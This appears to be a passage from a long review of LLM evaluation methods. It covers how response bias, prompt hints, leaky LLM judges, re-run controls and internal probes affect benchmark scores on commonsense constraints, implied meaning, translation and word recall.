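In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" in only one of ten tries. That test used written replies and a distance of 50 metres, while Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of two words without generating a reply. As with the multiple-choice benchmarks discussed earlier, the method of reading the answer may have changed the result.

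### One hundred checked pairs

Li and colleagues also built two benchmarks. The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) has 500 prompts about everyday choices in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, may conflict with an unstated constraint. The prompts include 142 questions where the constraint applies and 141 rewrites where it doesn't. The rest mostly vary how strong the cue is or how explicit the constraint is.

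The 14 models tested on HOB had the most trouble with presence constraints, which require an object to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. They averaged 61.5% correct on these questions and between 82% and 93% on the other four kinds. However, HOB's rewrites often changed much more than the constraint. The researchers checked 100 rewrites, and only four were close enough to the originals to count as minimal pairs.

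The second benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each with two versions that are matched much more closely than those in the first benchmark. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by at most two words. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four people agreed on the action and the edit reversed their choice.

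Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. The last column gives their accuracy on the Active versions of the 16 presence scenarios.

| Model | p(Active) | p(Removed) | S | Presence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
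| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. A test with only Active questions therefore makes every one of them look better than it is. The size of the overstatement follows from a simple formula:

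accuracy on Active − average accuracy on both = ½ × (constraints wrongly applied − constraints missed)

GPT-5.4 wrongly applied about 31% of constraints and missed about 8%. Its 92% accuracy on the Active questions is therefore about 11 points above its average over both versions. Pairing the two versions also changes the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the Active questions but ranked fourth on selectivity, behind DeepSeek R1, which ranked fifth on the Active questions.

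The human score is probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Raters also found the Removed versions less natural (about 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5) than the Active ones (4.0 to 4.2). The odd wording might have made some models more likely to answer as if the question were a trick.

The last column shows that response bias doesn't explain all the errors, because several models often failed to apply a constraint that did exist in the presence scenarios. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly in Wunderlich's test, but got 69% on the 16 presence scenarios. A model's score on one famous question can therefore be a poor guide to how it does even on questions of the same type.

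Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause of the same length about the colour of the couch's cover. The difference was 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and at most 7 for the other models. The clause does add content to the prompt, but the models could have inferred it, so the gain suggests that they had failed to use knowledge they already had.

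### Prompts tested on both versions

On HOB, Li and colleagues first tried telling the model to list the conditions necessary for achieving the goal before answering. They counted a prompt as solved only if all ten of a model's answers to it were right.

| Model | All 500 prompts | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
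| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

The instruction raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score by nearly 7 points, but it made the model worse on the questions it was supposed to fix, those where the constraint applied. The model got much better on questions where the constraint was absent, and this gain outweighed the loss. The model seems to have moved away from the cautious answer.

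GPT-5.4 improved on both types, so a simple shift towards one kind of answer does not explain its 9-point gain. On CORE-100, though, the same instruction did not improve its selectivity. Its accuracy on the Active questions hardly changed, but it wrongly applied constraints about 5 points more often, and S fell by 0.04. That change was not significant after the Holm correction for multiple tests, so the evidence that the instruction did harm is also weak.

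On CORE-100, the researchers tested three prompts on four models: the instruction to list conditions, a request to think step by step, and an instruction to break the goal into steps or resources. They had preregistered these 12 comparisons. A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. They kept it separate because it came close to giving away what the benchmark tests. The table gives the change in S.

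| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine it unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.31 |

Of the 12 preregistered comparisons, only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.04 from breaking down the goal was significant after correction. No comparison's 95% interval extended beyond a gain of 0.10, so large improvements in these averages are unlikely.

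DeepSeek R1 also shows a small gain that disappears when Active questions are paired with Removed ones. Telling it to list conditions raised its accuracy on Active questions by 2.6 points, but raised its wrong use of constraints on Removed questions by 3.6 points.

Asking the same model, R1, to imagine that the resource was missing had a much larger effect. R1 wrongly applied constraints 31 points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on Active questions changed by only 0.3 points, so a test limited to those questions would have shown almost none of this decline. The model seems to have answered as if the imagined obstacle were real.

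### A judge that knew too much

Grading can create the same kind of bias. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 replies after a simple program had extracted the choice from each. When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, its results matched the program's every time.

The researchers then gave the judge the same notes for both versions of a scenario, including the constraint from the Active version. The judge still correctly graded all 360 replies to questions with a real constraint, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct replies to Removed questions as wrong. A researcher who relied on these grades would conclude that the models were applying constraints everywhere, when in fact the judge was.

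HOB's grades may not have been as bad, because it used a different judge and its notes for Removed questions stated that there was no constraint. Still, two people who checked a sample of the grades agreed with the judge on 75% and 87% of replies to Removed questions, compared with 89–97% for the other types. HOB's results for Removed questions, including much of Llama 4 Scout's gain, are therefore less certain than the rest.

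### Does this explain Jo's result?

Li and colleagues did not test STAR, so their results do not refute Jo's. Their prompt most similar to STAR was an instruction to break down the goal, which they gave to four models, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6.

The CORE-100 average is also not very sensitive to fixes for the car wash mistake, because only 16 of the 100 scenarios have presence constraints. Sonnet 4.5 already answered 69% of those correctly, so a prompt that fixed the rest and changed nothing else would raise the model's overall selectivity by only about 0.05.

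GPT-5.4's results are stronger evidence against the prompts that Li and colleagues did test. All of its errors on Active questions were in the presence scenarios, where it scored 47%, so it had plenty of room to improve there. Yet the prompts for step-by-step reasoning, listing conditions and breaking down the goal each raised its Active accuracy by only 0.4 points. If that whole gain came from presence scenarios, its score on them would have risen to about 50%.

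CORE-100's format may have made it harder for these prompts to work. Models had to put their choice on the first line, while the added instructions told them to list conditions or steps before answering. A model that followed the format would write its reasoning after its choice, unless it had reasoned out of sight first. Jo's follow-up suggests that answering first could remove the benefit, and GPT-5.4 gained on HOB, which allowed free-form replies. DeepSeek R1, the only model with a significant gain on CORE-100, reasons before its visible reply, but so does GPT-OSS-120B, whose selectivity fell with the same prompt. Li and colleagues say they cannot attribute the disagreement between their two benchmarks to any one difference.

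In the 100-trial test, every one of Jo's replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. This is some evidence against a mere preference for "drive", which would not explain why the replies mentioned the car's location. Jo's explanation is therefore plausible for this question, but the test does not show what the model would do if the user only wanted a gift card from the car wash.

A researcher could test this easily by running the ten-line prompt on both versions of the car wash question, with and without STAR. If the model with STAR answered "drive" for washing the car and "walk" for buying the gift card, the framework would have helped it use the constraint. If it answered "drive" both times, much of the 85-point gain could be response bias. A further test on CORE-100's other presence scenarios, with the answer moved to the end of the reply, would then show whether the result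 holds beyond this well-known question.

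## Instructions on how to interpret what a speaker means

To answer the car wash question, a model has to supply an unstated fact about the world, but in conversation it often has to infer an unstated intention. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may want the window shut. Linguists use the term "conversational implicature" for what a speaker conveys without stating it.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) introduces a benchmark of questions that speakers use to imply a comment. "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" is normally a question about plans. In one scenario, an adult child asks it mockingly after seeing a parent's messy dining area, implying that the parent can't manage the house. In another, a friend asks it with a raised eyebrow after several nights in, and means "let's go out". The model reads the question and the situation, then picks the implied comment from a list.

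Arai and Ren had a language model write the scenarios. They gave it an everyday question and an intent far from the question's usual purpose. The 23 intents included insulting, warning, inviting and thanking. The model had to describe a situation that made the intent obvious without stating it, then write the implied comment. It could decline if nobody would use the question that way. Crowd workers checked the results. The benchmark has 819 instances, 400 of which form a hard set.

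The answer key is less certain than a science test's. At least four out of five human readers agreed on only about 81% of the instances. *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs* criticises studies in this field for assuming a single correct interpretation when people naturally differ. Arai and Ren also had people write 192 scenarios, which raters thought more likely than the machine-written ones to lead a listener to the intended comment. A model may therefore lose marks for a reasonable reading of some instances.

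### Four instructions

On the hard items, asking models to explain their choice made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 did best without the request and Llama 3.3 70B did best with it. One likely reason for the small effect is that the printed reply format puts the chosen option before the explanation, so the explanation comes too late to help.

Arai and Ren found two patterns in the models' mistakes. Models often chose a harsher reading than people did. In one item, they took a sibling's "confident demeanor" for condescension, while human readers saw an offer of cooperation. Models also read too much into single details. When a parent looked "sheepish" while repeating a request, a model inferred regret about an earlier decision, while people saw only awkwardness about asking again.

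The researchers wrote two prompts to counter these mistakes, a third that sets out steps of reasoning, and a fourth that combines the other three.

| Prompt | What it tells the model | Kind of answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable | Be generous about the speaker's intent and don't assume malice without evidence | Kinder readings |
| Conservative | Don't draw an implication from a detail unless it clearly matters to the question | Weaker inferences |
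| Reasoning | Identify the intent of the bare question, ask how the situation changes it, then choose | Perhaps the less usual reading |
| Combined | All of the above | A mixture |

They tested the prompts on six OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano, the smallest, rose from 41% to 73%, and GPT-5-mini rose from 71% to 81%. The larger models barely changed, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 82%. The reasoning prompt helped more than the charitable and conservative ones, which produced similar gains.

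Chance can't explain either gain. The percentages limit how many answers could have gone from right to wrong. If GPT-5-mini answered 819 items, it got 156 wrong under the new prompt. In the worst case, it had gotten all 156 right before, and 238 other answers went from wrong to right. McNemar's test still gives a p-value of about 0.00004 in that case, and the result for GPT-5-nano is far stronger. Choosing the best of four prompts inflates a score on this many items by a point or two at most.

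Weaker models gained the most percentage points, partly because they had more room to improve. GPT-5-nano gained 32 of the 41 points between its baseline and GPT-4o's score (78%), and GPT-5-mini gained 10 of 11 (91%). The larger models' lack of progress is hard to interpret because people disagree about so many of the answers. These models scored below the average human reader, so they had some room to improve, but perhaps not much.

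GPT-4o's score of 82% may be a little too high. The machine-written scenarios that Arai and Ren print in their paper came from GPT-4o. If it wrote the whole benchmark, the score partly measures its agreement with its own interpretations.

### Did the small models already have the ability?

None of the four prompts contains a fact about any scenario, so GPT-5-nano must have found its extra right answers either by making better use of each question and its own knowledge, or by following a hint about which kind of answer is usually right. Only the first explanation would show that the model already had the ability.

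The charitable prompt clearly contains such a hint. Arai and Ren wrote it after seeing models choose readings that were too harsh, then tested it on the same benchmark. If the harsh option is usually wrong there, telling a model to be charitable partly tells it the answers, and it could score higher by avoiding harsh options without understanding the speaker any better. The reasoning prompt may contain a hint too. It asks how the situation changes the question's intent, which suggests that the ordinary reading is wrong, and the researchers had deliberately chosen intents far from that reading.

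Two results suggest that hints don't fully explain the gains. The largest gain came from the reasoning prompt, which has no advice about kindness or malice. The charitable and conservative prompts helped about equally, although they contain warnings about different mistakes. If each worked only by steering models away from one kind of option, equal gains would be a coincidence. A shared cause, such as longer reasoning, seems more likely. GPT-5-nano can do hidden reasoning before it replies, and any added instruction might make it reason for longer. The model would then be making better use of what it already knows, but the gains would not show that the advice about speakers mattered.

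A model that interprets 73% of these questions correctly when given a procedure has more ability than its plain score of 41% suggests. But an ordinary user won't supply the procedure, so the 41% score better describes the performance that user will get.

To find out how much of the gain comes from hints, a researcher could write two situations for each question, one with a well-meaning speaker and one with a hostile speaker. DRInQ already puts the same question in different situations, so it would be easy to adapt. If the instruction to "be charitable" helps a model understand people, accuracy should rise, or at least not fall, in both situations. If the instruction only biases it toward kind interpretations, accuracy should rise for well-meaning speakers and fall for hostile ones.

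The same experiment should also test an instruction that is as long as the charitable one but gives no advice about speakers, and another that says "be suspicious of the speaker's motives". If the suspicious prompt helps as much as the charitable one, the improvement probably comes from extra thinking. If it helps only with hostile speakers, the improvement comes from the hint about their motives.

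### Facts and interpretation in translated conversation

DRInQ compares different instructions while the facts stay the same. A September 2026 study of translation changes both. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, had seven models translate film and television dialogue between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist for each scenario, averaging about 16 yes-or-no criteria on meaning, tone and social fit, and then judged the translations. The score is the average share of criteria met. On about 1,090 difficult scenarios per model, the four sets of instructions gave these results:

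| Instructions | What they add | Score | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | An order to translate literally | 36.4% | – |
| Direct with context | Facts about the conversation | 40.3% | +3.9 points |
| Structured | Advice to consider purpose, audience, tone and culture | 49.0% | +8.7 points |
| Cultural | Detail about the two languages and cultures | 51.3% | +2.3 points |

Scores rose by 8.7 points with advice on interpretation and by 3.9 with facts about the scene, but the baseline makes this comparison unfair. The direct prompt, which serves as the baseline, includes an instruction not to "adapt tone or register", while about four-fifths of the checklist criteria concern how natural, well judged and socially fitting the translation is. Some of the 8.7 points must therefore come from removing that instruction. The researchers kept the instruction when they added the facts,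 so the model was told who was speaking to whom but could not adjust its tone to suit them. The 3.9 points therefore probably understate how much the facts can help.

Results by language fit this explanation. The structured prompt added 13.3 points for translations into Korean, where verb endings and titles mark politeness and the checklists have the most social criteria. It added only 3.6 points for translations into Arabic. A fairer baseline prompt would be "translate this message". Testing the context and the advice against it, separately and together, would show how much each adds and whether the advice works only when the model has the context.

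The last step also changes more than one thing, because the cultural prompt both adds cultural notes and changes the instructions, for example by encouraging liberal translation and bracketed explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same kind of notes when it wrote the checklists, so the translating model may learn from the notes what the judge will look for. Each set of instructions is also longer than the one before, and Haznitrama and Oh did not control for length.

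Another problem probably makes the last gain look too small. The researchers chose some of the difficult scenarios because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had failed on them, apparently while using the cultural prompt. That model's score fell by 9.2 points at the last step. The other six models gained about 4.1 points on average, compared with 2.3 for all seven.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, gained most, which is the opposite of the DRInQ result. Its score rose from 44.9% with context to 64.1% with the structured prompt and 75.2% with the cultural one. Tiny Aya, the smallest model, scored 28.7%, 28.1% and 30.2% under the same three conditions. The instruction to translate literally may have lowered the scores of the better translators most. Under the direct prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.3%, slightly below Flash Lite's 41.0%.

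Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge. Haznitrama and Oh compared its marks for its own translations with those of two other models and found no sign that it favoured its own. But this comparison tests only the marking. Gemini also wrote the criteria, so its translations may fit them better than other models' translations do.

### Steps for short replies, intentions for long conversations

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, compared two kinds of reasoning prompt. Their benchmark has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese, on implied meaning, irony, jokes and similar topics. Some items are short stories written for testing. Others are brief exchanges in which the model must decide whether a reply means yes or no, such as "I'm more of a night owl" in answer to "Are you a morning person?" The rest are longer conversations from television comedies.

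One prompt asked eight models to think step by step, and the other asked them what the speaker really thought or intended. With either prompt, each model first wrote only its reasoning, then received the question again with that reasoning attached and answered it. The researchers switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning so it would not interfere.

Step-by-step prompts helped most with the brief exchanges, raising accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across the two languages. Speaker-intent prompts helped most with the long conversations, adding 4.6 points, and neither type of prompt did much for the short stories. The brief exchanges may require an extra inference to get a yes or no from an indirect reply, while the long conversations may require keeping track of what each person wants. The step-by-step gain was clearly larger for brief exchanges than for stories, but the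 results do not rule out that speaker-intent prompts help about equally across all the tasks.

Cao and colleagues tried three wordings of each prompt, including the plain baseline. Average accuracy varied by 0.3 points across the baseline wordings, 1.5 across the step-by-step wordings and 1.6 across the speaker-intent wordings. This variation matters because the average gains were only 0.5 points for step-by-step prompts and 2.2 for speaker-intent prompts. One step-by-step wording, which told the model to consider each option in turn, scored slightly below the baseline.

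This doesn't quite show that reasoning prompts are more sensitive to wording, because their wordings also differ more in what they ask for. The baseline wordings are close paraphrases, such as "You will read short stories" and "Here is a short story". But one speaker-intent wording asks only for the speaker's true intention, while another asks about thoughts, feelings and perspectives. A fair test would reword every prompt to the same degree.

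The best speaker-intent wording asked what the person thinks or wants "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". Like "be charitable", this steers the model away from a wrong answer, at least in the six kinds of task for which the researchers labelled the wrong options, because the literal reading is one of them.

The models' errors suggest that this happened to some extent. On the English stories, speaker-intent prompts cut the share of errors that were literal readings from 79% to 73%, while step-by-step prompts raised it slightly. Combined with the overall error rates, these shares suggest that literal mistakes fell by roughly 3.6 points and other mistakes rose by roughly 0.8. Most of the avoided mistakes became right answers, but some models rejected the literal reading without finding the intended one.

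The stories lack a control set in which speakers mean what they say. In one story, a boy who doesn't want to eat boiled sprouts tells his mother he has a stomach-ache. A matched version could say that he had been ill since the morning. A model that can interpret what speakers mean should change its answer, while one that has learned to avoid the literal option would still answer that he was making an excuse.

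### Which models benefit

PILAPS also complicates the finding that interpretive prompts help weaker models most. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged across English and Chinese.

| Model | Baseline | Step by step | Speaker's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.2% | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.2% | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7% | −2.0 | +2.0 |
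| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.5% | +1.9 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.7% | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% | +5.1 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.7% | +0.4 | +0.8 |

The strongest model got slightly worse with both prompts. It had little room to improve, and on the long conversations it already scored higher than the ten native speakers tested in each language. But the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, also gained almost nothing from being asked about the speaker's intent. Two Llama models gained the most, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and the other with 70 billion.

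A prompt like this can help only if the model can follow it and wouldn't do the same thing without it. That would explain why the weakest and strongest models in PILAPS gained little, and why Tiny Aya didn't benefit from the structured translation prompt. It would also fit the DRInQ results if GPT-5-nano is weak at interpreting people unprompted but good at following a procedure. But almost any pattern of gains could fit this explanation after the fact. A proper test would first measure how well each model does each step, such as stating what a speaker wants, and then predict which models the full prompt will help.

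## Cues that recover words a model failed to produce

A new prompt can raise a model's score because the model already knew the answers or because the prompt helped it guess them. Telling which requires evidence of what the model knew before the prompt changed. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this evidence by giving models dictionary-style definitions and asking for the word.

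Researchers asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word that means the belief that countries should manage their foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. The right word was "unilateralism", which the model chose from four options in every order the researchers tried. When they told it that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 new attempts.

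People have similar trouble when a word is on the tip of their tongue. Psychologists call a word "available" if it is stored in memory and "accessible" if the person can produce it on demand. In the three-share account of a score, an available but inaccessible word counts as knowledge the model has but doesn't use.

### How the study sorted failures

The study used 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions, which a language model had reworded so that they no longer matched the dictionary. It tested six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. A model failed an item if none of its 21 attempts gave an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15–29% of the English items and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. The two sets came from different kinds of dictionary, and the Chinese set was harder by design, so the gap doesn't show that the models know less Chinese.

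Xia and colleagues then tested each missed word with a four-option question, asked four times with the options in a different order each time. They counted the word as recognised if the model chose it at least three times and as unrecognised if it did so at most once, and left out words chosen twice. Recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

Recognition is weak evidence of storage because a model can choose whichever option fits the definition best. When the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, models consistently chose the wrong one in 28–41% of cases. A stricter test used more confusing options and required the model to define the word. On the four models that took it, the ratios fell to 3.9 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. The researchers therefore relied mainly on a test in which the model had to produce the word itself.

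### Running the same prompt again

In the production test, each model tried again to produce the words it had missed, with or without a hint. The hint was the word's first letter in English or its first character in Chinese.

| What the model received | Attempts | English failures resolved | Chinese failures resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, new random seed | 20 | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 20 | 61.6% | 34.3% |
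| Wrong first letter or character | 21 | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| The same prompt, new random seed | 5 | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| A request to think step by step | 5 | 34.8% | 7.3% |

The re-run in the first row is the most important control. If a model would produce a word in 5% of attempts, it has a 36% chance of missing it 20 times in a row, and a 64% chance of producing it at least once in the next 20. Some of the original failures were therefore due to chance, and a new prompt that had no effect would have seemed to fix about 11% of the English failures. Compared with the re-run, the correct cue added 50.3 percentage points in English and 29.8 in Chinese.

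This control matters most when a tester retries only the failed items. In an ordinary paired comparison, chance gains and losses tend to cancel out, but an item that has already failed can only improve. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an edited prompt fixed six of GPT-4o-mini's answers to 42 items and spoiled four. A tester who retried only the failures would have counted six gains instead of a net gain of two. Rerunning an unchanged prompt changed one answer.

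More recent models also recover from some failures without help. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested models on simulated aircraft emergencies and recorded each goal they missed or safety rule they broke. About 35% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not recur in its other runs of the same task.

The re-run should happen at the same time as the test of the new prompt, because a commercial model's behaviour can change from day to day. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of how models read diagrams, sent identical requests three days apart. Of 797 pairs, 63 were right only on the earlier date and 35 only on the later one. An imbalance that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). A new prompt tested only on the later date would have looked worse than it was.

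### Does the first letter give the answer away?

Only someone who knows the answer can write the correct cue, so the cue is not content-neutral. The 50-point gain is therefore evidence about what the models had stored, and a user who doesn't know the word couldn't get it.

The request to think step by step told the model to reason about the meaning, list a few candidates and choose one, without revealing anything about the missing word. With five attempts each, it resolved 31.1 percentage points more of the English failures than the re-run did, but only 5.8 points more of the Chinese ones.

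The letter "u" can't supply the rest of "unilateralism", so the model must have already learned the word. But the letter does rule out "isolationism" and most other wrong answers. The model could search the words it knows beginning with "u" for one that fits the definition. Xia and colleagues call this constrained search and say they can't separate it from direct recall. Both depend on words the model has stored, but in a constrained search the cue helps the model choose among them.

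Several checks limit how much the narrowing can explain:

- Cues for invented words almost never worked. Models produced the intended non-word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. The prompt asked for a real word, however, so this doesn't rule out a search through real words.
- Cues for real but wrong words worked less well than cues for the answer. When the wrong word fitted the definition about as well, models produced the right one in 61.8% of English cases and the wrong one in 32.9%. This comparison covers only 44 definitions, and in Chinese there was almost no difference.
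- If narrowing the choice were the main benefit, letters that begin few words should help much more than common ones. The cue resolved 65% of failures for the third of words with the rarest first letters and 56% for the third with the commonest.

A definition might also fit several words, in which case the cue would only tell the model which one the researchers meant. Three people checked 640 English items that models had failed, and a majority judged only 330 to have a single answer. But the cue added 50.5 points on those 330 items and 50.1 on the others, which suggests that ambiguity does not explain the gain.

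Wrong cues lowered production below the re-run, by 6.4 points in English and 3.2 in Chinese, so the improvement did not come from receiving just any hint. The drop is weaker evidence that false cues interfere with recall, because a model that follows a hint to find a word beginning with "b" has to reject "unilateralism" even if it has retrieved it.

Given correct cues, models also recovered 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised. Failing a multiple-choice question is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

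*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact, which gave away no part of the answer. The fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it. The passage gives more context than an ordinary question, but every fact was tested the same way. In reasoning models, thinking recovered 40–65% of stored facts, as mentioned earlier, but only 5–20% of those apparently not stored. So a separate measure of storage predicted which failures a general prompt change was more likely to fix.

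### Prompted answers and internal probabilities

Researchers can also look for knowledge in the probabilities a model calculates before it chooses a word. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) is an early account of how these probabilities differ from prompted answers. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A tester can read the two probabilities directly, or show the model the phrase and ask which word is likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to understand a question about language.

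Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with prompted answers on six models, using tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Direct probabilities usually performed at least as well. The two measures agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a prompted question about language does not prove that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

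Prompted answers are sometimes a better measure than probabilities. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences such as taking "some" to mean "not all", and nearly all models scored lower on direct probabilities than on prompted answers. A model that scores low on one measure may therefore have knowledge that the other would reveal.

### Reading answers from internal activity

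A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whether an answer to a factual question was correct. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 other questions, using 1,000 sampled answers to each.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, but the probe ranked both versions of the Volvo answer above every BMW answer. Across all the questions, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any measure based on the models' output, with an average relative gap of 40%. In 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

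*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to a harder task, in which a model reads the record of a failed job by a team of AI agents and must name the earliest step that caused the failure. On records averaging nine steps, Qwen2.5-7B named the right step 14% of the time with the best of three prompts, while a probe of the same model found it 48% of the time. The percentages imply a test set of about 63 records, so these scores are roughly 9 and 30 right answers.

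Zheng and colleagues say that the models contain the answer but don't output it. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples of failing steps, while the prompted model was given none. If mistakes tend to come early in these records, the probe could score well just by detecting a step's position, and the researchers report no baseline that uses position alone. They also tried probes at two places in every layer of the model. Choosing the best place on the test records would inflate the score, just as picking the best of many prompts does.

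### Information that a model never uses

Even when a probe detects the right property, the model may not use that information to produce its answers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in a small model trained on strings of brackets. Probes of its internal activity could detect how deeply the brackets were nested, a measure of distance, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the information about depth and distance had almost no effect on the model's performance, but performance collapsed when the model's access to the bracket that had to close next was blocked.

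*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the two main checks for this problem. In the first, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels to see how well it can score by memorising. In the second, they remove the information from the model, as in the bracket study, and test whether the model's behaviour changes.

Xia and colleagues trained a probe to predict which words a model would fail to name. It scored between 0.58 and 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple baseline, which counted how often the other five models had failed on the same word, scored between 0.86 and 0.93. The probe seems to have detected mostly that some words are hard for every model, which reveals little about what a particular model knows.

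Besides reading the information, Zheng and colleagues tried to make the model use it. Their method, grafting, finds parts of the model that tend to focus on the failing step, takes a vote among them, and pushes the model's output towards the winner. Grafting beat the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of records. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 14% to 30% on the shorter records, but only from 7% to 11% on the longer ones, a difference of one answer.

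These gains are better evidence than the probe scores alone, because the model itself gives the improved answers. But the researchers used labelled examples to choose which parts of the model contributed to the answer, so some of the skill may come from that selection. Grafting also creates a connection that the model may not have used before, so although it shows that the model contained useful information, a prompt might never bring that information out.

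### When a choice contradicts the model's own estimates

A simpler approach is to ask a model for the facts and the conclusion separately. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of two rivers is longer, and also asked for each river's length. They did the same with building heights, city populations and seven other quantities. Getting these estimates requires no trained probe, so the method does not teach the model the answer.

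The models would have been right substantially more often if they had followed their own numbers. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Of the shortcuts tested, the order of the two names influenced all the models most. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. Models also tended to choose the more famous item.

The comparison slightly favours the estimates, because the researchers used the most confident of three estimates for each quantity but measured the accuracy of the choices across six wordings, with the names in both orders. Still, the results suggest that models could score higher by using their existing knowledge better. A general request to think raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 models by 5–9 points, and their choices agreed with their separate estimates more often by about the same amount.

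Thinking didn't make the models fully consistent. In many of the replies that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose first and then write numbers that supported its choice. In others, the numbers differed from those it had given when asked directly. A tester who wants to know whether a model had the facts should therefore ask for them separately, before asking for a choice.

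## Expert personas, tone and fuller instructions

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published advice to give a model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". A role is a content-neutral change because it contains no facts about any benchmark item. It might help if it makes the model answer more like an expert.

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in the Wharton School report *Playing Pretend*, tested personas on six models from OpenAI and Google. The models answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which gives ten options per question. They answered each question 25 times with a baseline prompt and 25 times with each of 11 personas. Eight personas were experts in different fields, and the others were a layperson, a young child and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

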